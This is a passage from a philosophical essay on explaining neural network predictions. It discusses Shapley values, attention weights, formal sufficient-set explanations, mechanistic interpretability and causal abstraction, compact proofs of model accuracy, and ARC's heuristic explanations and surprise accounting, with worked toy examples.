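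When a model has a single feature, completeness forces that feature's score to equal the output minus the average output. Suppose two models estimate an applicant's risk of default from his debt alone. Both give him a risk of 0.6 and have an average output of 0.4, so his debt scores 0.2 in each. But a little more debt would raise his risk to 0.7 in one model and lower it to 0.5 in the other, and we can't tell from the score which model we have.

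Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this also happens with many features, provided that the models are varied enough, as neural networks usually are. Suppose somebody uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. If she correctly identifies every rising model at least 80 per cent of the time, she will also call some falling models rising at least about 80 per cent of the time. She could do as well by ignoring the scores and guessing "rising" 80 per cent of the time.

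This result concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for networks that people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they used the scores to guess whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images.

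People use Shapley values to answer questions about small changes, even if the values were never meant for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. They suggest deciding exactly what we want to know and then querying the model directly. For ten features of a reasonably smooth model, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect sensitivity to a small change over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The lender's model has only eight possible inputs, so we could try them all.

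In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that if features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once reflect the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every feature in order. If two features carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A ranking that never changes must then be wrong about one of the models. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, and they recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties.

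Their preprint is about a feature's importance over many cases, so it doesn't directly concern single predictions. The instability also may not be a fault in the explanations, since faithful accounts of two models should differ if the models rely on different features. An applicant wants to know why the lender's model rejected him, and the average of 25 models that the lender didn't use may not tell him. The instability matters more if we want to learn about borrowers in general.

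Different methods can also disagree about the same model. Schuster and Boge argue that we should trust an explanation only if several methods produce consistent results, because there is normally no known correct explanation to compare it with. They add that agreement isn't enough because the methods may all be wrong, and that each method should first give consistent results in similar cases. I think this is reasonable for methods that answer the same question. But some of the disagreement about the lending decision is harmless, because the applicant may not be able to usefully change the facts that guaranteed a refusal. And if we had used several methods that change one fact at a time, they would have agreed in every similar case that nothing about him mattered.

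### Do attention weights explain?

Some networks produce numbers that look like explanations. When a language model processes a word, components called attention heads assign weights to other words in the text, which determine how much information each head takes from them. Suppose the lender has a language model read the man's letter, and a head puts most of its weight on "unemployed" just before the model writes "refuse". That weight alone doesn't show that the model refused him because he was unemployed.

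In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against using attention weights to explain a prediction. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they found that very different weights could lead to the same prediction, and concluded that no particular set of weights could be considered its explanation. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that the weights might offer *an* explanation without being the only one.

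The lending example gives the reply some support. Replacing "no job" with a job doesn't change the decision, but that doesn't mean his unemployment had nothing to do with it. Still, the reply shows only that the weights could be explanatory. To find out whether they are, we have to intervene. The statute paper does this for a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the predictions change.

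*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses such removals to learn which heads to rely on. In one example, a language model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal from a report of an American football game. One head gives high weights to the distances of his three field goals, while two others focus on apparently unrelated parts of the report. Averaging all the heads therefore mixes useful weights with useless ones. Instead, the method removes random pieces of text from a set of training examples, measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes, and gives each head a coefficient that helps predict these effects. For a new text, it combines the heads' weights using the same coefficients, with no further removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that this works about as well as methods that do many removals for every text, and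 takes several times less computation.

So attention weights do contain information about what influences a model, but we need experiments to extract it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that attempts to settle the original dispute have been inconclusive. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026) still calls the question contested, and notes that most of the evidence came from models that classify text, not models that write it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that combining attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, generally works better than using attention alone.

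### How large a network can we handle?

Sufficient sets come with a guarantee that scores and attention weights lack, but proving it can take a lot of computation. To show that a set is sufficient, we have to show that every input that matches it gets the same output. We can check the lender's eight inputs quickly. For a network that classifies images, a program has to prove it, and *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) identifies the computation these proofs require as an obstacle to using the method on realistic images.

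Removing many features at once would save time, but we can't just remove every feature that passes the test on its own. In the lending example, the model still refuses the man if we let only his job vary, or only his late payments. If we let both vary, his debt alone doesn't guarantee a refusal. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calculates a limit on the combined effect of a batch of features, and removes the batch only if even the worst combination couldn't change the output.

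They tested this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. For one digit network, whose images have 784 pixels, the previous best tool took about 57 seconds per image to find a sufficient set, averaging 160 pixels. The new method found sets averaging 122 pixels in under 6 seconds. These sets aren't always minimal, because the calculated limits are conservative. A further exact search reduced the average to 114 pixels and brought the total time to 34 seconds. They also report the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on small colour photographs.

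This is good progress, but the guarantee is much weaker than the one in the lending example. It covers only images in which each of the other pixels changes by at most 0.05, on a scale that usually runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A similar guarantee for the lender would be that it refuses anyone without a job whose application is otherwise almost identical to this man's.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the computation the proofs need by restricting the type of model. An additive model computes a separate number from each feature and adds them up, so a program can examine the features one by one. But this paper too reports that the underlying proof methods don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models. So nobody can yet compute this kind of explanation for a large language model, although it was the easiest kind to find for the lender. Even if somebody could, a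 set of a hundred pixels or words may be hard to understand as a reason for the prediction.

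## What do findings about a network's internal mechanisms explain?

Two lending programs can give exactly the same outputs even if one first checks whether an applicant has a job and the other first checks his debts. We cannot find out which program refused him by varying the inputs, so we have to look inside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to do this for neural networks. They look for a fairly simple algorithm that a trained network carries out, and for the parts of the network that carry it out.

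Some researchers look for the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and call those parts a *circuit*. Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Rabiza (2024) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that such findings are mechanistic explanations of the kind biologists give, and compares them to causal narratives.

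### Swapping activations

Suppose a staircase light has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and is on when exactly one switch is up. A tiny network predicts whether the light is on. Its inputs *a* and *b* are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for a switch that is down, and it computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

An output above 0.5 means "on". With one switch up, *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 0, so the output is 1. With both up, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 1, so the output is 0.

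We can make a claim about how the network does this, and test it, in four steps:

1. Propose a simpler algorithm. Let *any* be 1 if at least one switch is up, and let *both* be 1 if both are. The algorithm says "on" if *any* is 1 and *both* is 0.
2. Map the algorithm's variables to activations. Here, *any* is 1 when *h*₁ is above 0.5, and *both* is 1 when *h*₂ is above 0.5.
3. Intervene on an activation. We run the network with both switches up, but replace *h*₂ with its value from a run with one switch up. Now *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 0, so the output is 2, which means "on".
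4. Make the corresponding change to the algorithm and compare. With both switches up, *any* is 1, and we set *both* to 0. The algorithm also says "on".

We then repeat this with other inputs, and with *h*₁. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output, which is 100 per cent in this example. Researchers would say that the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which roughly means that interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as interventions on the corresponding activations.

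The test can also refute a claim. We could predict the light equally well by checking whether only the upstairs switch is up, and then whether only the downstairs switch is up. But *h*₁ and *h*₂ have the same values in both cases, so this network can't work that way.

Researchers can also test a circuit without saying what it computes, by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the outputs change. This is a weaker test, because a part that could do the job alone may not be doing it in the intact network, just as the atom bomb would have destroyed the bridge if the saboteurs hadn't. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether their circuit was *complete*. If we remove the same component from a complete circuit and from the whole network, the two should still behave alike. A circuit that leaves out a backup component fails this test, because removing the main component disrupts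 the circuit but not the whole network.

### Matching the steps

Both staircase algorithms give the right outputs, but only one describes what happens inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, base their account of faithfulness on this difference. They think a network that has learned to generalise contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its computations on the things it has learned to represent. An account of the network is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that, on the inputs we are interested in, the activations it predicts at each layer also match the network's.

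Mechanistic explanations require a sequence whose steps match the network's steps. These steps are causal stages, not justifications. A high value of *h*₂ lowers the output, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to accept that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a mechanistic explanation should follow a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps. On their view, citing the law that all metals expand when heated doesn't explain mechanistically why a rod got longer. A mechanistic explanation would say that the rod's atoms vibrated more vigorously and moved further apart.

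They also want an account precise enough to run as a program, so we could use it to derive the output. We can derive the output from either staircase algorithm, but the faithful one is the one whose intermediate steps match the network's. This requirement is close to Strevens's, that a derivation follow the causes.

Requiring a chain without gaps is much stricter than anything Scriven or Lewis asked for. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining one kind of explanation, and they accept that others are useful. Their definition also covers only the model, not the larger system that uses it. A circuit may explain why GPT-2 gave "Mary" a high probability, but a whole answer also depends on the program that picks the words.

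They do discuss justification when they consider whether to trust a model. If an AI recommends a stock, they say, we may want to believe the recommendation because of facts about the business, not just because the AI has been right before. A faithful account includes those facts only if the model relied on them. If the model recommended the stock because the company's name resembled those of past winners, a faithful account would give us no good reason to buy it.

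We also need to know when an activation represents something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from work by Jacqueline Harding. In the chest X-ray example, an activation represents the laterality marker if it varies with the marker, the network uses this information in its task, and we can make the network misrepresent an image. To test the last condition, we could copy the activation from a run on a marked image into a run on an unmarked one and see whether the network responds as if the marker were there.

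The requirement that the network use the information is easy to overlook. Some researchers could predict from a language model's activations whether the statement it was reading was true, and described this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that information isn't a belief unless it affects what the model does in an appropriate way. We can read the number of switches that are up from *h*₁, but we could also read it from a spare activation that copied *h*₁ and had no effect on the output.

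### Thousands of explanations of one network

If we are looking for *the* explanation inside a network, it matters whether our tests can identify just one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to search thoroughly. In their main example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR ("exclusive or").

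In one study, researchers listed every possible circuit in a network, ran each one without the rest of the network, and found that 85 computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also started with an algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for it in the network. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, but tested only two algorithms by hand. Both matched the network perfectly, with a total of 159 such mappings across the two algorithms.

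As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

These numbers probably overstate the disagreement. Most of the explanations come from the weaker test, in which a circuit only has to work alone. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different places. But a signal passes through several layers, so two places may be successive stages of one causal chain. Even different algorithms needn't conflict. We could describe the staircase network as counting the switches that are up and outputting "on" if the count is one. This description passes the swapping test if we map the count to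 *h*₁ and *h*₂ together. The algorithm differs from the one with *any* and *both*, but a count of 0, 1 or 2 contains the same information as those two variables, so both descriptions are true.

Still, some explanations do conflict. In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers studying the same algorithmic task produced explanations of the same model that seemed valid, but Wilson Wu and colleagues later pointed out that the proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

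Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has only one implicit explanation. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't roughly true. In their version, it would be a miracle if networks predicted so well without capturing any of the world's structure, or if an account of a network predicted its activations layer after layer without being roughly right.

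Neither use of the argument is fully convincing. The covid-19 networks predicted well at their own hospitals because they had learned to recognise markers, and the model that squares the number of days perfectly predicts how many tiles a builder lays without reproducing how he lays them. If several rival accounts of a network pass the same tests, the argument supports all of them equally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that predicting the activations themselves is harder than sorting them into zeros and ones, which is what Méloux and colleagues did. A stricter test would eliminate some of the rivals, but we don't know whether it would leave only one.

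It is also unclear how far these results apply to large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. Perhaps a network that has to do many things has less spare capacity, in which case language models might have fewer competing explanations. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

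### What makes one explanation better?

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from the two conflicting explanations and addresses how to choose between explanations that all seem valid. It collects "explanatory virtues" from several traditions in the philosophy of science. These are properties that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true, not just more pleasing.

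An explanation is *accurate* if it makes the data we already have probable, and *fruitful* if it does the same for new data. It is *unifying* if it connects many observations. It can be *simple* in at least three ways: it can mention few entities, have a short description, or be the output of a short program. Appealing to general laws, as Hempel required, is also a virtue, but here an explanation can do without them.

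The physicist David Deutsch added that a good explanation is *hard to vary*, meaning that we can't easily adjust it to fit whatever we happen to observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Suppose an explanation takes 10 bits to state and gives the data a probability of 1/8. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of that probability minus its length in bits, or −3 − 10 = −13. Adding an exception that takes 5 more bits to state and raises the probability to 1/4 lowers the score to −2 − 15 = −17, so the exception isn't worth adding. If every small change lowers the score, the explanation is hard to vary.

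This is a useful way to detect excuses, but it won't always settle a dispute between rival explanations. A local maximum only has to score higher than the explanations near it, so two completely different explanations can both be hard to vary. We could choose the one with the higher score, but the scores depend on how we measure complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that nobody has settled on a measure for explanations of networks. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring simpler explanations still left more than one. They also doubt that we should reject an explanation merely because it involves one more neuron than its rival.

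Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that circuit explanations are accurate and testable but do little to unify. Researchers usually describe one circuit for one task, and seldom ask whether related tasks share components or whether any law determines which circuits a network will learn. One exception is work on "induction heads", a type of attention head that language models seem to reuse for many tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also wonder whether cataloguing everything a model represents is much different from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved.

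Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, also draw on Deutsch in wanting an explanation of a model to be open to criticism, hard to vary, and independent of its proposer's authority. Their example is a network that distinguishes cows from camels but fails on new photographs. The explanation is that it actually distinguishes meadows from deserts, because the cows in its training images stood in meadows and the camels in deserts. We can test this with a photograph of a cow in a desert, and if we replaced "meadow" with "aeroplane", it would no longer explain the failures.

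They then tested an explanation of a real network that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using images of tissue. According to the explanation, aggressive tumour features raise the risk score, while well-formed tissue and organised immune cells lower it. They moved a small window across the slides, so each image included slightly more of a feature than the last. Fat cells mixed with tumour cells raised the score, as expected. But healthy glands often raised it too, and immune cells sometimes did, which contradicted the explanation.

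Schirris and colleagues also gave the explanation to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and asked it to predict the network's scores for 132 images. It achieved 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did equally well with a much cruder explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. They suspect that their test was too coarse to show the difference between the explanations, because it only distinguished high scores from low ones. But by their own standard the equal results are a bad sign, because they suggest that we could change most of the explanation's details without making the predictions worse.

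The explanation wouldn't have been faithful in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense even with a perfect result, because it describes what in the image affects the score but not the steps in between. The staircase algorithm that the swapping test refuted would also do well on this kind of test.

### When the mapping does the work

The swapping test depends on how we map the algorithm's variables to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow any mapping, we can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables itself, so the match results from the mapping and doesn't show what the network does.

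Their experiments suggest that this worry also applies in practice. They tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. With flexible mappings, they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which roughly means that they read each variable from a weighted sum of activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and a network might store some information in ways that linear mappings miss. If we allow any mapping at all, though, we will find whatever we look for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping can be, but they found that as training went on, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect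 match. Perhaps a simple mapping is evidence that the network has learned the algorithm.

One could reply that linear mappings may be enough in practice. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a variable that a trained large language model both used and stored non-linearly, although researchers had found clearly non-linear storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences. This gives the reply some support, but researchers mostly use linear methods, so they would probably miss such variables even if there were many.

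### Is there one right way to divide up a network?

Some philosophers think the search for a single explanation is a mistake. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the assumption that there is "One True Decomposition" of a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without assuming that only one of these levels is real, and a part at one level often has its own mechanism at a lower level.

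Williams and colleagues' main example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a network's activations as combinations of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers call these items *features* and try to match each with something recognisable, such as a dog. With a longer list, the feature for dogs may split into separate features for terriers and poodles. Many researchers see this as a problem because they want to know which list is the true one. Williams and colleagues reply that both lists may be useful for different purposes. They say we should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps us understand causes, predict what the network does, and change it.

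They also think researchers separate the study of mechanisms too sharply from the study of behaviour, because errors can reveal how a system works. For example, a child who says that 52 − 38 is 26 is probably subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. We can infer this from the answer alone, although we would need an intervention to confirm a similar guess about a network's activations.

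Their pluralism deals well with the two descriptions of the staircase network, one in terms of counting switches and the other in terms of checking *any* and *both*. It doesn't help when two explanations at the same level and with the same purpose differ, which is the kind of case Méloux and colleagues searched for. If one group says a network uses a mechanism and another says it doesn't, they can't both be right, however useful both explanations are.

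Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation found this way can still help us predict and control the network, which might satisfy a pragmatist. That is a good defence of the method as a tool, but an intervention can change a network's behaviour without showing how the network normally produces it, just as pushing a parked car moves it without showing how it moves when driven.

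We may be able to compare networks without first agreeing on how to describe them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a step toward this by focusing on implementations rather than interpretations, partly because an interpretation may explain only some of what a network does. Such comparisons could help us find out whether a result about one network applies to another, but they wouldn't by themselves explain how either network works. Similarly, we can discover that two watches have the same mechanism without knowing how it keeps time.

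### Concepts that people don't have

All of this assumes that an account exists that is short enough for a person to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption "explanatory optimism" and admit that they have no argument for it. A network might rely on what they call alien concepts, which matter to its behaviour but no human could grasp. If it relied mostly on these, we could have an explanation that matched the network at every layer and still not understand it.

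They compare their optimism to the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people with enough time, notes and good tools could similarly understand any intelligence of a comparable kind. But simulating something isn't the same as understanding it. With enough paper, a person could already do all of a network's arithmetic and still not know why the result came out as it did, just as someone could check the four colour theorem by hand without learning why it is true.

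A weaker form of optimism is the view that we can understand *most* of a network's important behaviour. This seems more plausible, and it would be enough for many purposes. "It distinguishes meadows from deserts" is easy to understand and explains why the network fails on a cow in a desert, even if the description is wrong about a few odd photographs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. How precise we need to be depends on what we want to do. An engineer who wants to make a model more polite can probably accept an account that is usually right, but someone who must guarantee that the model will never do a certain thing can't ignore the exceptions.

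## Does explaining a network's behaviour require a proof?

We can prove every output of a neural network by writing down its arithmetic. Take the staircase network, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two switches is up and 0 otherwise. With both switches up, it computes the following:

```
1. a = 1, b = 1            (the input)
2. a + b = 2
3. h1 = max(0, 2) = 2
4. a + b - 1 = 1
5. h2 = max(0, 1) = 1
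6. 2 x h2 = 2
7. output = 2 - 2 = 0
```

This is the network's trace for that input. Each line after the first follows from earlier lines by the network's formulas and the rules of arithmetic, so the trace is a derivation. It gives us conclusive grounds for believing that the output is 0. It also follows the causal order, since the computer has to calculate the earlier numbers to get the later ones. So the trace is a sequence of justifications on all three readings of the phrase.

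But the trace leaves out most of what we would want to know, including that the network checks whether exactly one switch is up and that *h*₂ is there to cancel *h*₁ when both switches are up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more generally in an appendix that every network has a trace for every input, and that this trace is a formal proof of the output but seldom a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

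Writing out the traces for all four inputs would prove that the network is always right, but it wouldn't help much. A better proof starts by noticing that the network uses only the number of switches that are up, which we can call *s*. If *s* is 0, the output is 0. If *s* is 1 or more, the output is

*s* − 2(*s* − 1) = 2 − *s*,

which is 1 when *s* is 1 and 0 when *s* is 2. This proof also shows what would happen if we connected eighteen more switches and added them all up in the same way. The output would still be above 0.5 only when exactly one switch was up. Proving that with traces would take 2²⁰ of them, or about a million.

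### Proving that a network is accurate

The staircase example suggests that understanding a network lets us write shorter proofs about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each one to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models gave the correct answer for 99.92 per cent of inputs.

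They also worked out how the models do it. The attention a model gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and the model copies whatever it attends to. So 40 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as 35, and the model outputs 40.

Each of their proofs establishes a lower bound on a model's accuracy and has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of this kind of model, and the second is a trace of that calculation on a particular model's weights. The trace is by far the longer part, so they measure a proof's length by counting arithmetic operations.

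The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that a model of this kind must get a sequence right if it gets certain simpler ones right, each containing at most three different values. For 5, 9, 40, 12, these include 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. The number of simpler sequences grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so this proof is called cubic. Sub-cubic proofs are shorter still because they treat parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for each.

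| Proof | Operations (about) | Accuracy proved, on average | Numbers left unexplained (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on one part's errors | 2 million | 0.0003% | 8,000 |

The averaging in the table shows how understanding a model can improve a proof. Suppose we want to prove a lower bound on *f* + *g*, where both depend on a switch *y*. When *y* is 0, *f* is 0 and *g* is between 9 and 11. When *y* is 1, *f* is 10 and *g* is between −1 and 1. The sum is therefore never below 9. But if we minimize each part separately, we get 0 and −1, which proves only that the sum is at least −1. We can do better by subtracting the average of *g* for each value of *y* from *g* and adding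 it to *f*. Then *f* is 10 in both cases and what remains of *g* is at least −1, so the sum is at least 9. This works because *g* depends mostly on *y*, which is the sort of fact we learn by studying how a model works.

### Do short proofs show understanding?

Gross and colleagues think that short proofs both require and provide understanding. They measure understanding by counting the numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the proof is right about the model's structure. The brute-force proof assumes nothing about the structure, so it leaves 64 output scores unexplained for each of 17 million inputs, or about a billion numbers in total. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer numbers unexplained.

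This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a proof that treats many cases separately will be long and will also leave many numbers unexplained. A short proof may also involve no understanding. The shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least zero, which is true of any model. The proof in the last row of the table gives a bound that is hardly better, although it is as short as the proof that gives a bound of 70 per cent.

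A comparison between models is more convincing. Some of the proofs assume that a model's attention to a number depends only on the number's size. This is nearly true of all the models, but where it was a more faithful description, Gross and colleagues could usually prove a higher accuracy with a proof of the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat compact proofs as a way of grading explanations that researchers have found by other methods. The model accuracy we can prove reflects how accurate the explanation is, and the length of the proof reflects how simple it is.

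If that is right, a good proof is evidence that somebody has an explanation, but needn't be the explanation. Gross and colleagues had worked out how the models find the largest number before they started on the proofs, and they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

They also found an obstacle that may matter more for large networks. Four matrices determine how much attention each number gets, and each has a simple approximation that is nearly right. But the proof had to allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful.

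For example, if 10,000 errors of +1 or −1 are unrelated, their total will probably be within 200 of zero. If we can't rule out that they all have the same sign, we have to allow for a total of up to 10,000 in either direction. To use the smaller figure in a proof, we would need to prove that the errors largely cancel, and there may be no short reason why they do.

### Assuming that there is no pattern

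The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that funded this work, concluded that proofs about large networks are unworkable in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper on compact proofs, says that proof is too strict a standard because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but we expect it because we know of no reason why zeros should be more or less common than other digits.

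ARC wants to use this kind of reasoning to explain networks. A *heuristic explanation* assumes that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out, and gives a best guess on that basis. For example, take the formula

(*x*₁ and *x*₂) and (*x*₂ and *x*₃),

where each variable is true half the time, independently of the others. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If we treat the brackets as unrelated, we will guess that the whole formula is true 1/16 of the time. Then somebody points out that *x*₂ appears in both brackets. The formula is true only when all three variables are, so we revise the guess to 1/8.

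A valid proof still supports its conclusion when we add more premises, whereas added premises can undermine one of Hempel's statistical explanations, as the case of John Jones's infection showed. ARC hopes that a heuristic explanation will be reliable once we have searched hard enough for structure.

It applied the method to the models that find the largest of four numbers. The resulting explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case, and its estimates come much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs do. The estimates aren't guaranteed, however, and may be badly wrong if there is a pattern nobody has noticed. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to be sure that a network will never do something dangerous.

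A heuristic explanation also needn't make sense to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a kind of explanation, written in a formal language, that could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to estimate what the network does.

### Counting surprises

If nobody has to understand an explanation, we need another way to tell whether it is any good. ARC proposes *surprise accounting*, which asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation, and adds any coincidences in the explanation itself:

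total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both are measured in bits. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10 bits.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs and combine them in pairs through seven gates, a mix of AND and OR, with NOT gates scattered among the connections. A final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but its output is always TRUE.

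1. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE. The total is 0 + 256 = **256 bits**.
2. The last gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing that it isn't an AND gate costs 1 bit. The total is 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about **107.25 bits**.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves are related. There are 15 pairs of corresponding connections. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT gate, and in the other seven, both have one or neither does. This makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125. The pattern costs 15 bits, so the total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about **107.17 bits**.
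4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and the reverse. This costs 7 more bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it implies that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, just as "not *A* or not *B*" is the opposite of "*A* and *B*". One half must therefore be true, so the output is always TRUE. The total is 23 + 0 = **23 bits**.

Only the last of these three explanations amounts to a proof. But checking all 256 inputs would also be a proof, and it would leave us with 256 separate coincidences. The accounting therefore distinguishes between two proofs of the same fact, as we would want.

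This is similar to Hempel's view that an explanation shows that we should have expected the event, except that it comes in degrees and counts the surprise of the premises against the explanation. It also allows for explanations of events that nobody could have expected. If Railton's uranium nucleus decays in a given year, about 33 bits of surprise will remain however well we explain it. On ARC's view, an explanation that leaves a lot of surprise is good enough if there is no better one. Even a table that lists every answer can be an adequate explanation of a network that has memorised its answers.

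ARC suggests deciding when to stop looking for more structure by comparing the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. The designer of this circuit chose the top half at random and then made the bottom half its opposite, so there was no more structure to find. The amount of selection is much harder to estimate for a trained network.

It is also unclear which bits to count. ARC's total includes bits for the patterns fitting, but apparently not for choosing these patterns out of all the ones we might have tried. Someone who tried a thousand patterns should perhaps add another 10 bits. That wouldn't matter here, since 33 bits is still far less than 107, but it could matter when two explanations have similar totals.

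### Outrageous coincidences

ARC's approach assumes that there is an explanation to find. ARC bases this assumption on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are confident about things they haven't proved. According to ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, his answer is that if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect somebody to be able to explain why, even without a proof.

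Prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have an informal argument for why this happens, but the only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved. If the informal argument explains the bias, an explanation doesn't need a proof.

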